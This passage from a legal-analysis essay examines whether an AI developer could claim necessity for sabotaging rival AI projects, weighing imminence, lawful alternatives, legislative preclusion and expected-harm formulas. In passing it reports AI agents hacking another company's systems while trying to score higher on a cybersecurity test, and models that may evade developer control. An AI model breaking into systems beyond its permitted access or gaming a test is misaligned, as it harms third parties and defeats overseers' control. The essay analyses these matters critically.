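Martin seems to have the better argument about Norman, who could judge from a detailed record of her husband's violence. A developer has no comparable record, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Mitchell's worry about "subjective predictions" applies more strongly to a company forecasting a new kind of event than to Norman predicting what her husband would do when he woke up.

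Courts in other states have disagreed in similar cases. New Mexico let a woman claim self-defense after she shot her husband as he lay awake in bed, while Pennsylvania rejected the claim of a woman who had killed her husband as he slept. North Carolina has not changed its position. When another defendant asked the court to overrule its decision in Norman's case, Justice Webb (1996) replied in a few sentences in *State v. Grant* that the court saw no reason to do so.

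### Lasting danger in German law

Such cases fit the German category of lasting danger (*Dauergefahr*), a danger that could turn into harm at any time. The usual example is a building on the point of collapse. The danger counts as present, so a person who acts against it does not have to show that the building would have fallen that day.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case much like Norman's in 2003. A woman had shot her violent husband while he slept. The court accepted that he could be a present danger even then, but thought that someone in her position could normally turn to the police or a women's shelter. It sent the case back for a new trial on whether she had an excuse. The court disagreed with Mitchell about timing but largely shared his view of the alternatives. Danielle Dubin's *A Woman's Cry for Help* urges American courts to adopt Germany's approach to battered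 women.

Steinhoff explains that German law separates self-defense, which requires an ongoing or imminent attack, from what he calls a justifying emergency, which can cover a more distant threat. In self-defense, the defender need not choose a milder method if it is even slightly less safe, and he may do considerably more harm than he prevents. A person who acts against a more distant threat faces stricter limits on both the method he chooses and the harm he does.

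Steinhoff goes further and argues that the target of early force may sometimes lawfully fight back, although he acknowledges that the leading German commentaries disagree. If he is right, a developer might be justified in sabotaging a rival, and the rival might be equally justified in resisting.

### Whether imminence is only a sign of necessity

Robinson and many other scholars treat imminence as evidence that force is necessary, because a person facing an immediate attack usually has no other way out. When that evidence is unreliable, as in the captive's case, they would decide by whether force is necessary. Robinson even criticizes the Model Penal Code's phrase "immediately necessary" because it might make the captive wait until the last morning.

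Allhoff agrees that the imminence requirement should be dropped. He argues that it makes a difference only when a person needs to use force against an attack that is not imminent, and that this is when it does the most harm. He also points out that the law already separates imminence from necessity by allowing unnecessary force against some imminent attacks. In nearly every state, someone who is attacked at home can use force even if he could safely run away.

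Ferzan thinks this view misunderstands self-defense, which she regards as a right to respond to aggression, so need alone is not enough. In one of her examples, A carries a gun, draws quickly and has a violent temper. His friend B is having an affair with A's wife, who will sooner or later confess. B will have no chance once A finds out, so if the law lets him act as early as an effective defense requires, he may kill A today. But A doesn't know about the affair and has threatened nobody. Ferzan concludes that the law should require some action by the aggressor, and that the imminence requirement does this.

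She also gives a numerical example in which there is now a 30 percent chance that A will try to kill B, and B has a 70 percent chance of stopping him by acting first. Later, the chance of an attack rises to 70 percent and B's chance of success falls to 30 percent. B does much better by acting now, but in seven out of ten cases he would be attacking someone who would never have attacked him, compared with three in ten if he waits. A rule based only on B's needs does not account for this difference.

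Ferzan agrees that the captive can act at once, but only because kidnapping is already an act of aggression. She says the same about Norman, whose husband was in effect holding her hostage.

Ferzan also had a larger case in mind, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American government defended it partly by arguing that, with weapons of mass destruction, it would be too late to act once an attack was imminent. She observes that when no such weapons had turned up, President Bush still called the war justified because Saddam Hussein might have acquired them. She argues that he would be right under a pure necessity standard.

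Her argument would be a serious obstacle for a developer that described a rival as an attacker, because a company that trains a model has not attacked anyone, even if the model might later prove lethal. The argument is much weaker against a plea of necessity, which doesn't require an aggressor. The owner of the hiker's cabin, for example, had done nothing. Ferzan says that doing harm now to prevent greater harm overall is a different claim from self-defense, and would allow it only in cases of extreme necessity.

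An argument about the role of the state would be a greater threat to a developer's necessity defense. The law professor George Fletcher, whom Ferzan also discusses, holds that individuals may use force only when the state has no time to act. Once a danger is imminent, he argues, the police cannot arrive in time and the legislature can no longer judge reliably whose interests should give way. Until then, the decision belongs to the police and the legislature.

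Ferzan replies that this is a more sophisticated form of the necessity argument. If private force depends on the state's inability to help, an abused woman whom the police have repeatedly failed should be allowed to act before the next attack, yet Fletcher rejects such claims. Benjamin Zipursky objects that Fletcher explains why people may act when danger is imminent but not why they may never act sooner.

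Both objections are good, but they mostly concern the police. Fletcher's point about the legislature is harder to reduce to necessity. Stopping a rival's project would impose large losses on some people for the sake of others, and a public body with months to consider those losses can decide whether they are worth it. It might decide badly, but who should decide is a separate question from whether the act would work.

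### A catastrophe without a date

Published forecasts about AI vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they were asked a similar question, when machines could fully take over every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116, 69 years later. Many of these researchers would probably give earlier dates now, after three more years of rapid progress. The forecasts also concern only what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe might come later or not at all.

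On the first reading of imminence, this uncertainty leaves almost no defense for someone who acts early. A prosecutor would only need to show that well-informed people had given dates decades apart, not that the developer's forecast was wrong.

The second reading looks more promising, but it depends on knowing roughly when the last effective chance to act will pass. A developer that thinks people could lose control of AI at any time can say every month that this may be the last chance. Ferzan objects similarly to the "immediately necessary" standard, arguing that if waiting always lowers the odds of success, acting is always immediately necessary. The requirement would then exclude almost nothing. The German category has the same weakness here, since if a danger might arise at any time in the next thirty years, nearly all the limits on the defense would have to come from the other requirements.

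Suppose instead that the warning is clear but comes very late. A company's tests show that a system is escaping human control, and the engineers think they have two days. A danger this close would satisfy even a strict court much more easily, and Fletcher's reasoning would also support the company, because no legislature could respond in two days. But in that time the company can do only what it is already able to do. If the act needs six months of preparation, that preparation has to begin before the warning arrives.

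This makes it hard for the developer to defend acting either early or late. If it starts early, its preparations are evidence that it had time to go to a regulator or a court, and the California Court of Appeal held in Hsiung's case that advance planning undermined a claimed emergency. Most judges would think the two-year lead in Yudkowsky's scenario long enough to ask a government for help, even though it may be very short for building a safe AGI. If the developer waits until the danger is obvious, the act may no longer work, and a federal defendant must show that he reasonably expected his conduct to prevent the harm.

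Planning a crime does not always rule out a defense. In 2017, Maryland's highest court considered the case of Karla Porter, an abused wife who had planned her husband's killing and hired a man to carry it out. *Clear and Present Danger* (2017), an article on a Maryland appellate blog, explains that the case depended on what counts as an imminent threat to a battered spouse. The court allowed her to argue imperfect self-defense, which can reduce murder to manslaughter but does not lead to an acquittal. California judges also accept that a person in an emergency may have some time to weigh the alternatives.

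The requirement that the danger be near is hardest to meet when the preparations are themselves illegal. A developer can lawfully build a way to shut down its own model and leave it unused for years. If an emergency comes, the only unlawful step may be defying a contract or an order that day. Sabotaging a rival or disabling chips around the world would probably involve crimes such as conspiracy or breaking into computers long before the final act. In Massachusetts, as Abrams noted in Leno's case, a defendant must have acted out of necessity the whole time he was breaking the law. Under that rule, a real emergency at the end would not excuse crimes the company had committed six months earlier.

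## Lawful alternatives and choices the legislature has already made

Even when a court finds that a danger was imminent, the necessity defense fails if the defendant had an adequate lawful way of dealing with it. This requirement overlaps with imminence, since a person with more time usually has more options. But the two requirements are separate, because someone in immediate danger may still be able to phone for help.

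### Calling the police

Joseph Miceli's case is an ordinary example. He suspected Matthew Linton, who lived on his block in California, of supplying methamphetamine to Miceli's partner, Brenda. She had bipolar disorder and a history of using the drug, and Miceli believed her life was in danger. On July 2, 1999, she left home after a quarrel and went to stay with Linton. Two days later Miceli saw Linton outside his house, crossed the street with a semiautomatic handgun, hit him in the face and chest with it, and kicked him after he fell.

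The trial judge would not instruct the jury on necessity, and the jury convicted Miceli of assault. According to Lexplug's case brief, *People v. Miceli*, the appeals court agreed with the judge because the normal response to an apparent criminal emergency is to call the police. Miceli had not called them about Brenda, and he offered no evidence that a call would have been futile. According to the brief, a general history of useless complaints about drug dealing does not excuse failing to report a specific emergency.

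The appeals court also worried about encouraging people to take the law into their own hands. It held the view that breaking the law to preempt "some future, necessarily speculative threat to life" is the greater evil, as quoted in a later California opinion excerpted by the legal research service Alexi.

A developer could easily make Miceli's mistake. If it has warned officials for years that AI is dangerous and they have done nothing, its warnings resemble general complaints about drug dealing. To satisfy a court like Miceli's, the developer would have to report the particular model it fears to someone with the power to act, or show why that would have been pointless.

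### What makes an alternative adequate

California judges accept that a defendant did not go to the authorities if there was no time or if it would have been futile. A few hours can be enough time. In the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway*, the defendant conceded that he could have contacted the authorities in the three hours between a threat and his crime, as far as time was concerned, but argued that contacting them was not an option for other reasons.

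Showing that a lawful alternative would be futile is harder. In the leading California case on futility, *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), an inmate escaped from prison to avoid a sexual attack by other inmates. The court allowed her a limited necessity defense if, among other conditions, she had no time to complain or a "history of futile complaints" made any result illusory, and she had no time or opportunity to go to court. A defendant may therefore not have to retry an alternative that has failed, but a prisoner whose complaints have all failed may still have to explain why she did not go to court.

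The animal-rights activist Wayne Hsiung faced this problem in 2026. He said he had asked the authorities for help dozens of times, including on the morning of one of the farm protests, and neither the sheriff nor the district attorney had acted. The California Court of Appeal pointed to a remedy he had not used. Under state law, anyone can swear before a magistrate that animal cruelty is taking place at a particular site, and the magistrate must then issue a search warrant. The court questioned Hsiung's claim that he had no legal means left. It had already found no emergency, so this was a secondary reason for rejecting his defense, but it suggests how thoroughly a defendant has to pursue lawful options.

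Whether a lawful alternative is adequate also depends on the defendant's means. The homeless man in *Eichorn* had no lawful place to sleep because he could not afford one. A leading AI developer can hire lawyers, lobbyists and publicists, and can get almost any official to return its calls. When Anthropic announced a delay in training on November 30, 2026, it had just raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record.

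Courts rarely say how likely a lawful alternative must be to succeed before it rules out the necessity defense. If only alternatives certain to work counted, people could break the law whenever they lost a political argument. But the defense would hardly ever be available if every lawful alternative counted, however unlikely to work, since anyone can write to a legislator. The Ninth Circuit came close to this stricter rule in a protest case, *United States v. Schoon*, by treating political action as always an alternative. Washington State's highest court, however, has let a climate protester argue to a jury that lawful efforts had failed.

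It also matters why a lawful step failed. A regulator might never answer the developer's report, or it might read the report, consult its own experts and decide that the danger doesn't justify a shutdown. The first is good evidence of futility. The second is a decision by the body responsible, and most judges would be reluctant to treat it as though the developer had had nowhere to turn. Yet a developer that believes everyone is about to die will think that a wrong answer is just as useless as no answer. This seems to me​ the point at which

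 the law and the developer's own reasoning are furthest apart.

### What a developer could lawfully do in late 2026

The simplest lawful step is for a developer to slow or stop its own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

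The delay gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this modeled figure was slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and its other research continues.

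Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is slightly less capable.

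OpenAI has also paused training, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A developer can also warn governments and the public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. Prosecutors would probably make the same argument to a jury.

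For a specific danger, a report to the authorities is closer to Miceli's telephone call. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a developer could presumably report a rival. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who warn the state's attorney general of a catastrophic danger.

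Officials seem to be paying attention. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office have demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries are much weaker than an order to stop, but they make it harder to argue that nobody would have listened.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

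Someone worried about an AI catastrophe could also sue a developer. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

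They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves
- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- putting powerful models into use that could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
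- putting models into use that their makers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the health or property of the community at large. This claim may be important because no California statute forbids a company to develop superintelligence. As evidence, the nonprofits cite recent incidents of hacking by AI systems and the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

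As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Other plaintiffs want similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

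These suits weaken a developer's necessity defense even if the plaintiffs eventually lose. While judges are considering whether to halt the same kind of work, a company will struggle to claim that it could not have gone to court. It may also have a better case than the nonprofits. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, which the nonprofits say they did by having to divert resources from other work. A developer could more easily show a loss if a rival's AI agent had broken into its servers.

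Courts are often slow, as Florida's pending motion shows, but a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so when a plaintiff has strong evidence of immediate harm. A developer with two years to act has time for an ordinary lawsuit, but one with only two days would probably have to ask for an emergency order or explain why it didn't.

The five companies also have to decide what to tell the court in San Francisco. If one denies that frontier AI poses a catastrophic danger and later pleads necessity for sabotaging a rival, prosecutors will read the denial to the jury.

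### If one firm stops and its rivals do not

The developer's natural reply, which has a good deal of truth in it, is that none of this stops its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries would probably have to coordinate.

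This shows that a pause by one company is inadequate, but not that all lawful steps are, and a court would consider them together. A company can pause, publish its evidence, report a rival's model and go to court in the same week. The AI Futures Project argues that the U.S. government could already require American companies to pace their work with very little preparation. If so, a developer's best lawful option is to persuade the government to do that, and pausing its own work might help show it was serious.

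A developer that kept training its own models would also have trouble explaining to a jury why it attacked another company's models before pausing its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A jury would expect a company that reached that conclusion to have stopped its own development before breaking into a competitor's servers.

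The developer's reply also weakens its defense of most illegal acts it might commit. If six weeks without pretraining at one leading company gains only days, sabotaging one rival's training run may not gain much more, because the rival's researchers would still have their existing models and other companies would carry on. The estimate concerns a delay at Anthropic, so it applies only roughly to sabotage. But a federal defendant must have reasonably expected its conduct to prevent the harm, and the more strongly a developer insists that stopping one company achieves nothing, the harder it is to claim that it expected to prevent the harm by stopping one rival. Only an act against the whole field would avoid this problem, and it would injure far more people.

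Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may stand in the way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses four companies of already illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

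A developer might honestly say that the law obstructs the step most likely to work, an agreement with its competitors to slow down. That is its best argument that it had no lawful alternative, but it supports a much milder offense than sabotage. If the company had to break some law, it could make the agreement openly, tell the government about it and accept the penalty. Since *Powers* requires the defendant's response to the danger to be reasonable, a prosecutor would ask why the company chose a more serious offense.

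### How a legislature can rule the defense out

A defendant with no lawful alternative can still lose if the legislature has already chosen between the competing harms. Lawyers call this legislative preclusion. The necessity defense is meant to cover situations that lawmakers did not foresee but would have wanted to exempt. If they did consider the situation, a judge who allowed the defense would be overruling them.

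Clauses (b) and (c) of section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code rule out the necessity defense when the legislature has already made the choice. Clause (b) applies if the Code or the law defining the offense provides "exceptions or defenses dealing with the specific situation involved." Under clause (c), a judge can also consider the wider purpose of the legislation, but a purpose to exclude the defense must be plain.

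California has not adopted the Code, but one of its statutes from Hsiung's case shows how clause (b) would work. It allows people to enter private property to feed or water an impounded animal that has gone without for more than 12 hours. Someone who broke in after three hours and pleaded necessity would be asking the judge to shorten the period the legislature set.

The federal hacking statute exempts the lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Prosecutors could argue that Congress considered whether to allow hacking to protect people, and allowed it only for government agencies. In 2017 and 2019, members of Congress proposed letting companies that had been hacked pursue the attackers into other networks, but neither bill passed. The failed bills are weak evidence that Congress meant to rule out private hacking,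 because most bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. The exception for agencies is stronger evidence, although a developer could answer that it concerns routine police and intelligence work and has little to do with a runaway AI system.

### Marijuana and ninety-two cats

The U.S. Supreme Court applied legislative preclusion in *Oakland Cannabis*. Justice Thomas wrote that even if federal courts can recognize a necessity defense, it cannot succeed when the legislature has made a "determination of values." Congress had found no accepted medical use for marijuana and had made an exception only for government-approved research, so Thomas would not add one for patients.

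Justice Stevens agreed that the cooperative should lose but thought this went too far. He would have left open whether a seriously ill patient could plead necessity if nothing else could prevent starvation or extraordinary suffering. His view leaves some room for a necessity defense in emergencies so severe that a general rule should not decide them. But only three justices held that view, and they had in mind a suffering patient, not an organization acting for others.

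California's best example is the case of Suzanna Youngblood, who in 1998 was keeping stray cats in a trailer measuring 7½ by 11 feet. Animal control officers in Sacramento County had told her she could have no more than four, so she moved 35 or 40 to the next county and then collected more. When an officer seized the trailer on New Year's Eve, it held 92 cats, many of them sick or starving. A jury convicted her of animal cruelty. She said she was saving the cats from animal control, which would have killed them.

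In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Suzanna Savedra Youngblood* (2001), Judge Nicholson held that Youngblood could not use the necessity defense, whatever she believed. State statutes specified how long a shelter had to keep a stray cat, when it had to release the cat to a rescue group and when it could kill it. In 1998, lawmakers had also formally found that shelters were better than private citizens at taking in animals. Nicholson concluded that these statutes "occupy the field of what to do with stray cats," and that Youngblood could not impose her own will over the public's.

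The legislature partly shared her aim. Its stated policy was that shelters should not kill any animal that someone might adopt, but it disagreed with her about how to save cats and who should do it. Similarly, if lawmakers agreed that AI could be catastrophic and set up reports and inspections to deal with the danger, a developer could not defend sabotage merely by saying that it shared the legislature's goal.

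Judges also refuse the defense to people who interfere with something the law protects. In *People v. Garziano*, a 1991 California case about protesters at an abortion clinic, the court refused to treat another person's exercise of a constitutional right as a harm to be prevented. Training an AI model has no such clear constitutional protection, but a court might still hesitate to treat a rival's lawful training as a harm that a competitor may break the law to stop.

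### Laws that regulate advanced AI without banning it

Legislatures have passed several laws regulating the most capable AI systems, but none of these laws prohibits the development of advanced AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, creates similar duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

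A prosecutor could argue from this that the legislatures have accepted the risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a model that evades its developer's control. So California's lawmakers considered roughly the danger that a developer would describe, and instead of a ban they chose transparency and reporting requirements, including a report within 24 hours in an emergency. Under Nicholson's reasoning, these rules occupy the field.

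The contrary argument is that regulating an activity doesn't mean accepting every disaster it might cause. Legislatures regulate vehicle lights in great detail, but nobody infers that they wanted to stop someone from driving without proper lights to get help for a fire, an example in Hawaii's commentary. They had ordinary driving in mind, and the driver doesn't dispute their judgment about that, whereas Youngblood disagreed with California's policy on exactly the animals it was written for.

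A developer could argue that SB 53 was likewise written for accidents that society survives. Fifty deaths is far short of human extinction, and a 15-day reporting deadline is useful only if someone survives to receive the report. The law also gives no official the power to halt a dangerous model. It is hard to believe that California's legislators considered an illegal act that would save everyone on Earth and decided to forbid it. This argument has some force under the Model Penal Code, because clause (c) excludes the defense only where the legislature's purpose to exclude it is plain. Clause (b) would not help the prosecution much either, since SB 53 does not define the crime of hacking or sabotage.

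Which argument is better probably depends on what the developer did. If it sabotaged a rival because it thought nobody should train such models, it disagreed with the legislature about the ordinary case, as Youngblood did. If it entered a stranger's server to stop an AI agent that was attacking a hospital that night, its situation was closer to that of the driver without lights. Lawmakers who required companies to report such an incident within 24 hours did not obviously intend the companies to do nothing else in the meantime.

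Europe's AI Act is a greater obstacle to the necessity defense, because it lets a public body act against a dangerous model. A developer therefore has a lawful alternative, and the Act shows how lawmakers wanted the problem handled. But Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organizations. If it does not cover models that a company is still testing, a developer could argue that the legislature had not addressed the most urgent case.

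The state laws would carry little weight in an American federal court, and Congress has not passed its own law on the safety of advanced AI. Its inaction is weak evidence of a plain legislative purpose, though prosecutors might call it a choice, since the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Congress has stated no judgment about AI like the one it made about marijuana.

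That could change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Amodei himself proposes that the government should be able to block both the training and the release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. If Congress enacts this proposal, a developer that fears a rival's model will have an agency to call, and prosecutors will be able to cite a federal statute that specifies who may stop the model.

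## Weighing the harm done against the harm avoided

If the legislature has left the matter open, the Model Penal Code has the judge or jury compare the harm the defendant did with the harm he meant to prevent, regardless of how he weighed the two himself. In Hawaii, as in New York, a defendant cannot win by arguing that a law is unwise. The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary explains that the decision to make something a crime deserves great weight.

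The Code compares the harm avoided with the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent, which can be greater than the damage in the particular case. A developer that broke into a rival's servers without altering any files would still have done some of the harm that hacking laws aim to prevent, because people cannot rely on a computer that strangers enter whenever they think it wise.

### How much greater the avoided harm must be

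The Code requires only that the harm avoided be "greater," so in theory a narrow margin is enough. Hawaii's statute copies that word, but its commentary describes a harm that "far outweighed" the other. Delaware's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils*, and New York's both use the phrase "clearly outweigh." Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, in the translation hosted by the legal database juris, requires that the protected interest "substantially outweighs" the other. German courts must also consider "the degree of the danger" facing the interests on each side, and therefore the probability of harm as well as its size.

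The Code's easier standard is also less common than its fame suggests. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* finds that a majority of states have refused to enact any general necessity defense, and that the others added significant restrictions. He calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere." None of these statutes defines "clearly" or "substantially" numerically, but a defendant should expect to lose in most places if the harm done is close in size to the harm avoided.

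### A simple formula

The statutes don't contain a formula, but a simple one captures the comparison. Suppose an act is certain to do harm of size C. Without the act, the probability of a catastrophe of size L is p, and with the act it is q. The act passes if

(p − q) × L > C.

Feinberg's hiker clearly avoids far more harm than she does. She would almost certainly die without the cabin, and breaking in almost certainly saves her, while the owner loses a window, some food and some furniture.

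A developer's case is harder to calculate. Suppose it thinks a rival's new model has a 3 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost $100 billion. Sabotaging the training run would destroy $500 million of work and cut the chance of the accident to 2 percent. That reduces the expected harm by $1 billion, twice the value of the work destroyed, so the sabotage passes under the Code, though a German court might not consider twice the harm "substantially" more.

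But q has to include any danger that the act itself creates. If the rival skips its safety tests to make up for lost time, and this adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk, then q is 2.6 percent. The expected benefit falls to $400 million, which is less than the $500 million in harm the act does directly. The act may also create a different kind of danger. If the rival's government could mistake the sabotage for a foreign attack, a 0.1 percent chance of a war costing $500 billion is equivalent to adding another half a percentage point to the risk of the original accident. With both dangers included, q is 3.1 percent, and the act does more harm than good even without the $500 million. When q is higher than p, a larger catastrophe makes the case for acting worse.

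Some lawyers have doubted that necessity should cover uncertain harms, because a rescue ship could always appear just after the crew has thrown people overboard. The Hawaii commentary replies that every defense based on a threat depends on probability, since nobody can be certain that an attacker with a raised knife will strike. It quotes an English textbook that would allow the defense where there is "a high degree of probability of disastrous consequences." That test is stricter than the formula, under which a low probability would be enough if the disaster were large enough.

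Because the Code starts from the defendant's honest beliefs about the facts, a court might have to use the developer's own estimates of p and q. People who expect a catastrophe may get these estimates badly wrong.

### When the catastrophe is very large

If L is the death of all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, an act that is certain to kill 1,000 people passes if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 8 million. The threshold is even lower for an act that only destroys property. If each life counts for $10 million, a developer could do $1 billion of damage to lower the risk by one in 80 million. Some people would also count all future generations, as Yudkowsky does when he defines pivotal acts by their effects a billion years later, and the required reduction in risk then becomes too small to be meaningful.

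No jury could tell a risk reduction of one in 80 million from no reduction, or from a slight increase. The formula would therefore justify almost anyone who sincerely claimed to be preventing the end of the world. It would also justify people on opposite sides. If two developers each believe that only their own model is safe, each can use the formula to defend sabotaging the other.

Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed mugger whose promise or threat is so enormous that his victim calculates it is worth handing over the wallet. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth had a similar worry. He complained that because the Model Penal Code does not require an imminent threat, citizens might try to justify "all manner of conduct by reference to overall good effects." Lord Justice Brooke quoted the passage in the Court of Appeal's decision in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined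 Twins)* (2001).

A developer could reply that its probabilities are not tiny. Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, and Yudkowsky puts it far higher. This is a good reply about p, but the formula depends on p minus q. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent may still have no idea whether a particular act of sabotage would lower it to 24 percent, leave it unchanged or raise it to 26 percent.

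One way to limit the formula is to ignore any catastrophe below some threshold of probability. Canada does this in effect by requiring the peril to be virtually certain. But a threshold that high would rule out acting against a 10 percent chance of extinction, although few people would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The problem with a low threshold is that its effect depends on how one divides up the danger. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and each of fifty AI projects has an independent 0.9 percent chance of causing a disaster. Every project falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 36 percent.

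A court could instead require a specific and demonstrable threat, such as test results showing that a particular model had tried to escape. This is closest to what judges already do, and it lets both sides argue about evidence instead of forecasts. However, when the threat is a rival's model, the rival usually holds the evidence. The most dangerous system might also behave well in every test, in which case the first clear demonstration of the danger would be the catastrophe. A specific threat can be improbable too, so courts would have fewer cases to consider but would still have to decide what to do when a real but unlikely danger is enormous.

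The remaining option is to discount estimates that come from unreliable methods. If a forecaster says 10 percent but forecasts of that kind deserve little trust, the court might treat the figure as 0.1 percent. With 8 billion lives at stake, 0.1 percent is still thousands of times more than the formula requires. A discount that grew in proportion to the size of the predicted catastrophe would solve this problem, but the court would then have to treat a forecast of 8 billion deaths as no more serious than a forecast of 8,000. Discounting also assumes that unreliable estimates are too high, when they could just as well be too low.

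Requiring a specific threat seems the least bad of these limits, mainly because a court can apply it. This requirement would sometimes forbid an act that would have saved everyone. A legislature could reasonably accept that, because many more people will wrongly believe they are about to save everyone than will be right.

### Whether the act would work

The act must also be likely to avert the harm, which is why U.S. federal law requires a reasonable expectation that it will and German law requires that it be an "adequate means" of doing so.

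Two Hawaii cases show how a defendant can fail on this point. In one, a driver was charged with resisting an order to stop after he drove away from a traffic stop. An appeals court rejected his choice-of-evils defense because driving away was not reasonably designed to avoid the physical harm he said threatened him or his passenger. In the other, from 2000, a man used force on his wife and claimed he was protecting her from marijuana. But he had already thrown the marijuana over a balcony railing, so the danger was gone and force could not lower p, which was already zero.

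A developer that attacks one rival has a harder case to make, because the danger has several sources. Suppose six companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 26 percent, and removing one company for good lowers it to about 23 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction, the formula easily justifies the attack, since cutting the risk to 8 billion people by more than three percentage points saves over 240 million lives in expectation. But a judge who asks whether the developer reasonably expected to *prevent* the catastrophe would probably say no, because it is almost as likely as before. The causal requirement therefore rules out some acts that the formula would justify, and the judge doesn't have to decide how small a probability is too small.

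Whether that is a fault in the law depends on the case. Reducing a risk by a seventh is valuable, and doctors do it routinely, but they do it with their patients' consent and without breaking the law.

The risks from different companies may not be independent. If the danger comes from whichever company first builds a system of a certain power, stopping the leader mostly changes which company builds it first. The benefit then depends on whether the second company is more careful, and if it is less careful, the sabotage has raised the risk.

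Sabotaging a training run would also only delay a company, which could start again. A delay can avert a harm if something else ends the danger in the meantime. The hiker's fire kept her warm for only three days, but that was long enough because the blizzard stopped. A developer that gains three months has only postponed the catastrophe unless it can say what will end the danger in that time, such as a vote in Congress or a safety technique that is nearly ready.

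The developer could answer that delay is valuable in itself. If everyone is going to die, three more months for 8 billion people adds up to 2 billion years of life. But that reasoning would justify sabotage every three months for as long as the danger lasted, and the Massachusetts court refused to excuse that sort of continuing private campaign in Leno's case. Of the developer's four acts, destroying its own dangerous model or stopping its own escaped agent would most clearly remove the danger it targeted.

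### Killing in English law

So far the formula has treated deaths as one more harm to be weighed, which English law mostly does not allow. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018) says that duress is a defense to every crime except murder, attempted murder and treason involving the death of the sovereign, and it applies the same guidance to necessity in the form of duress of circumstances.

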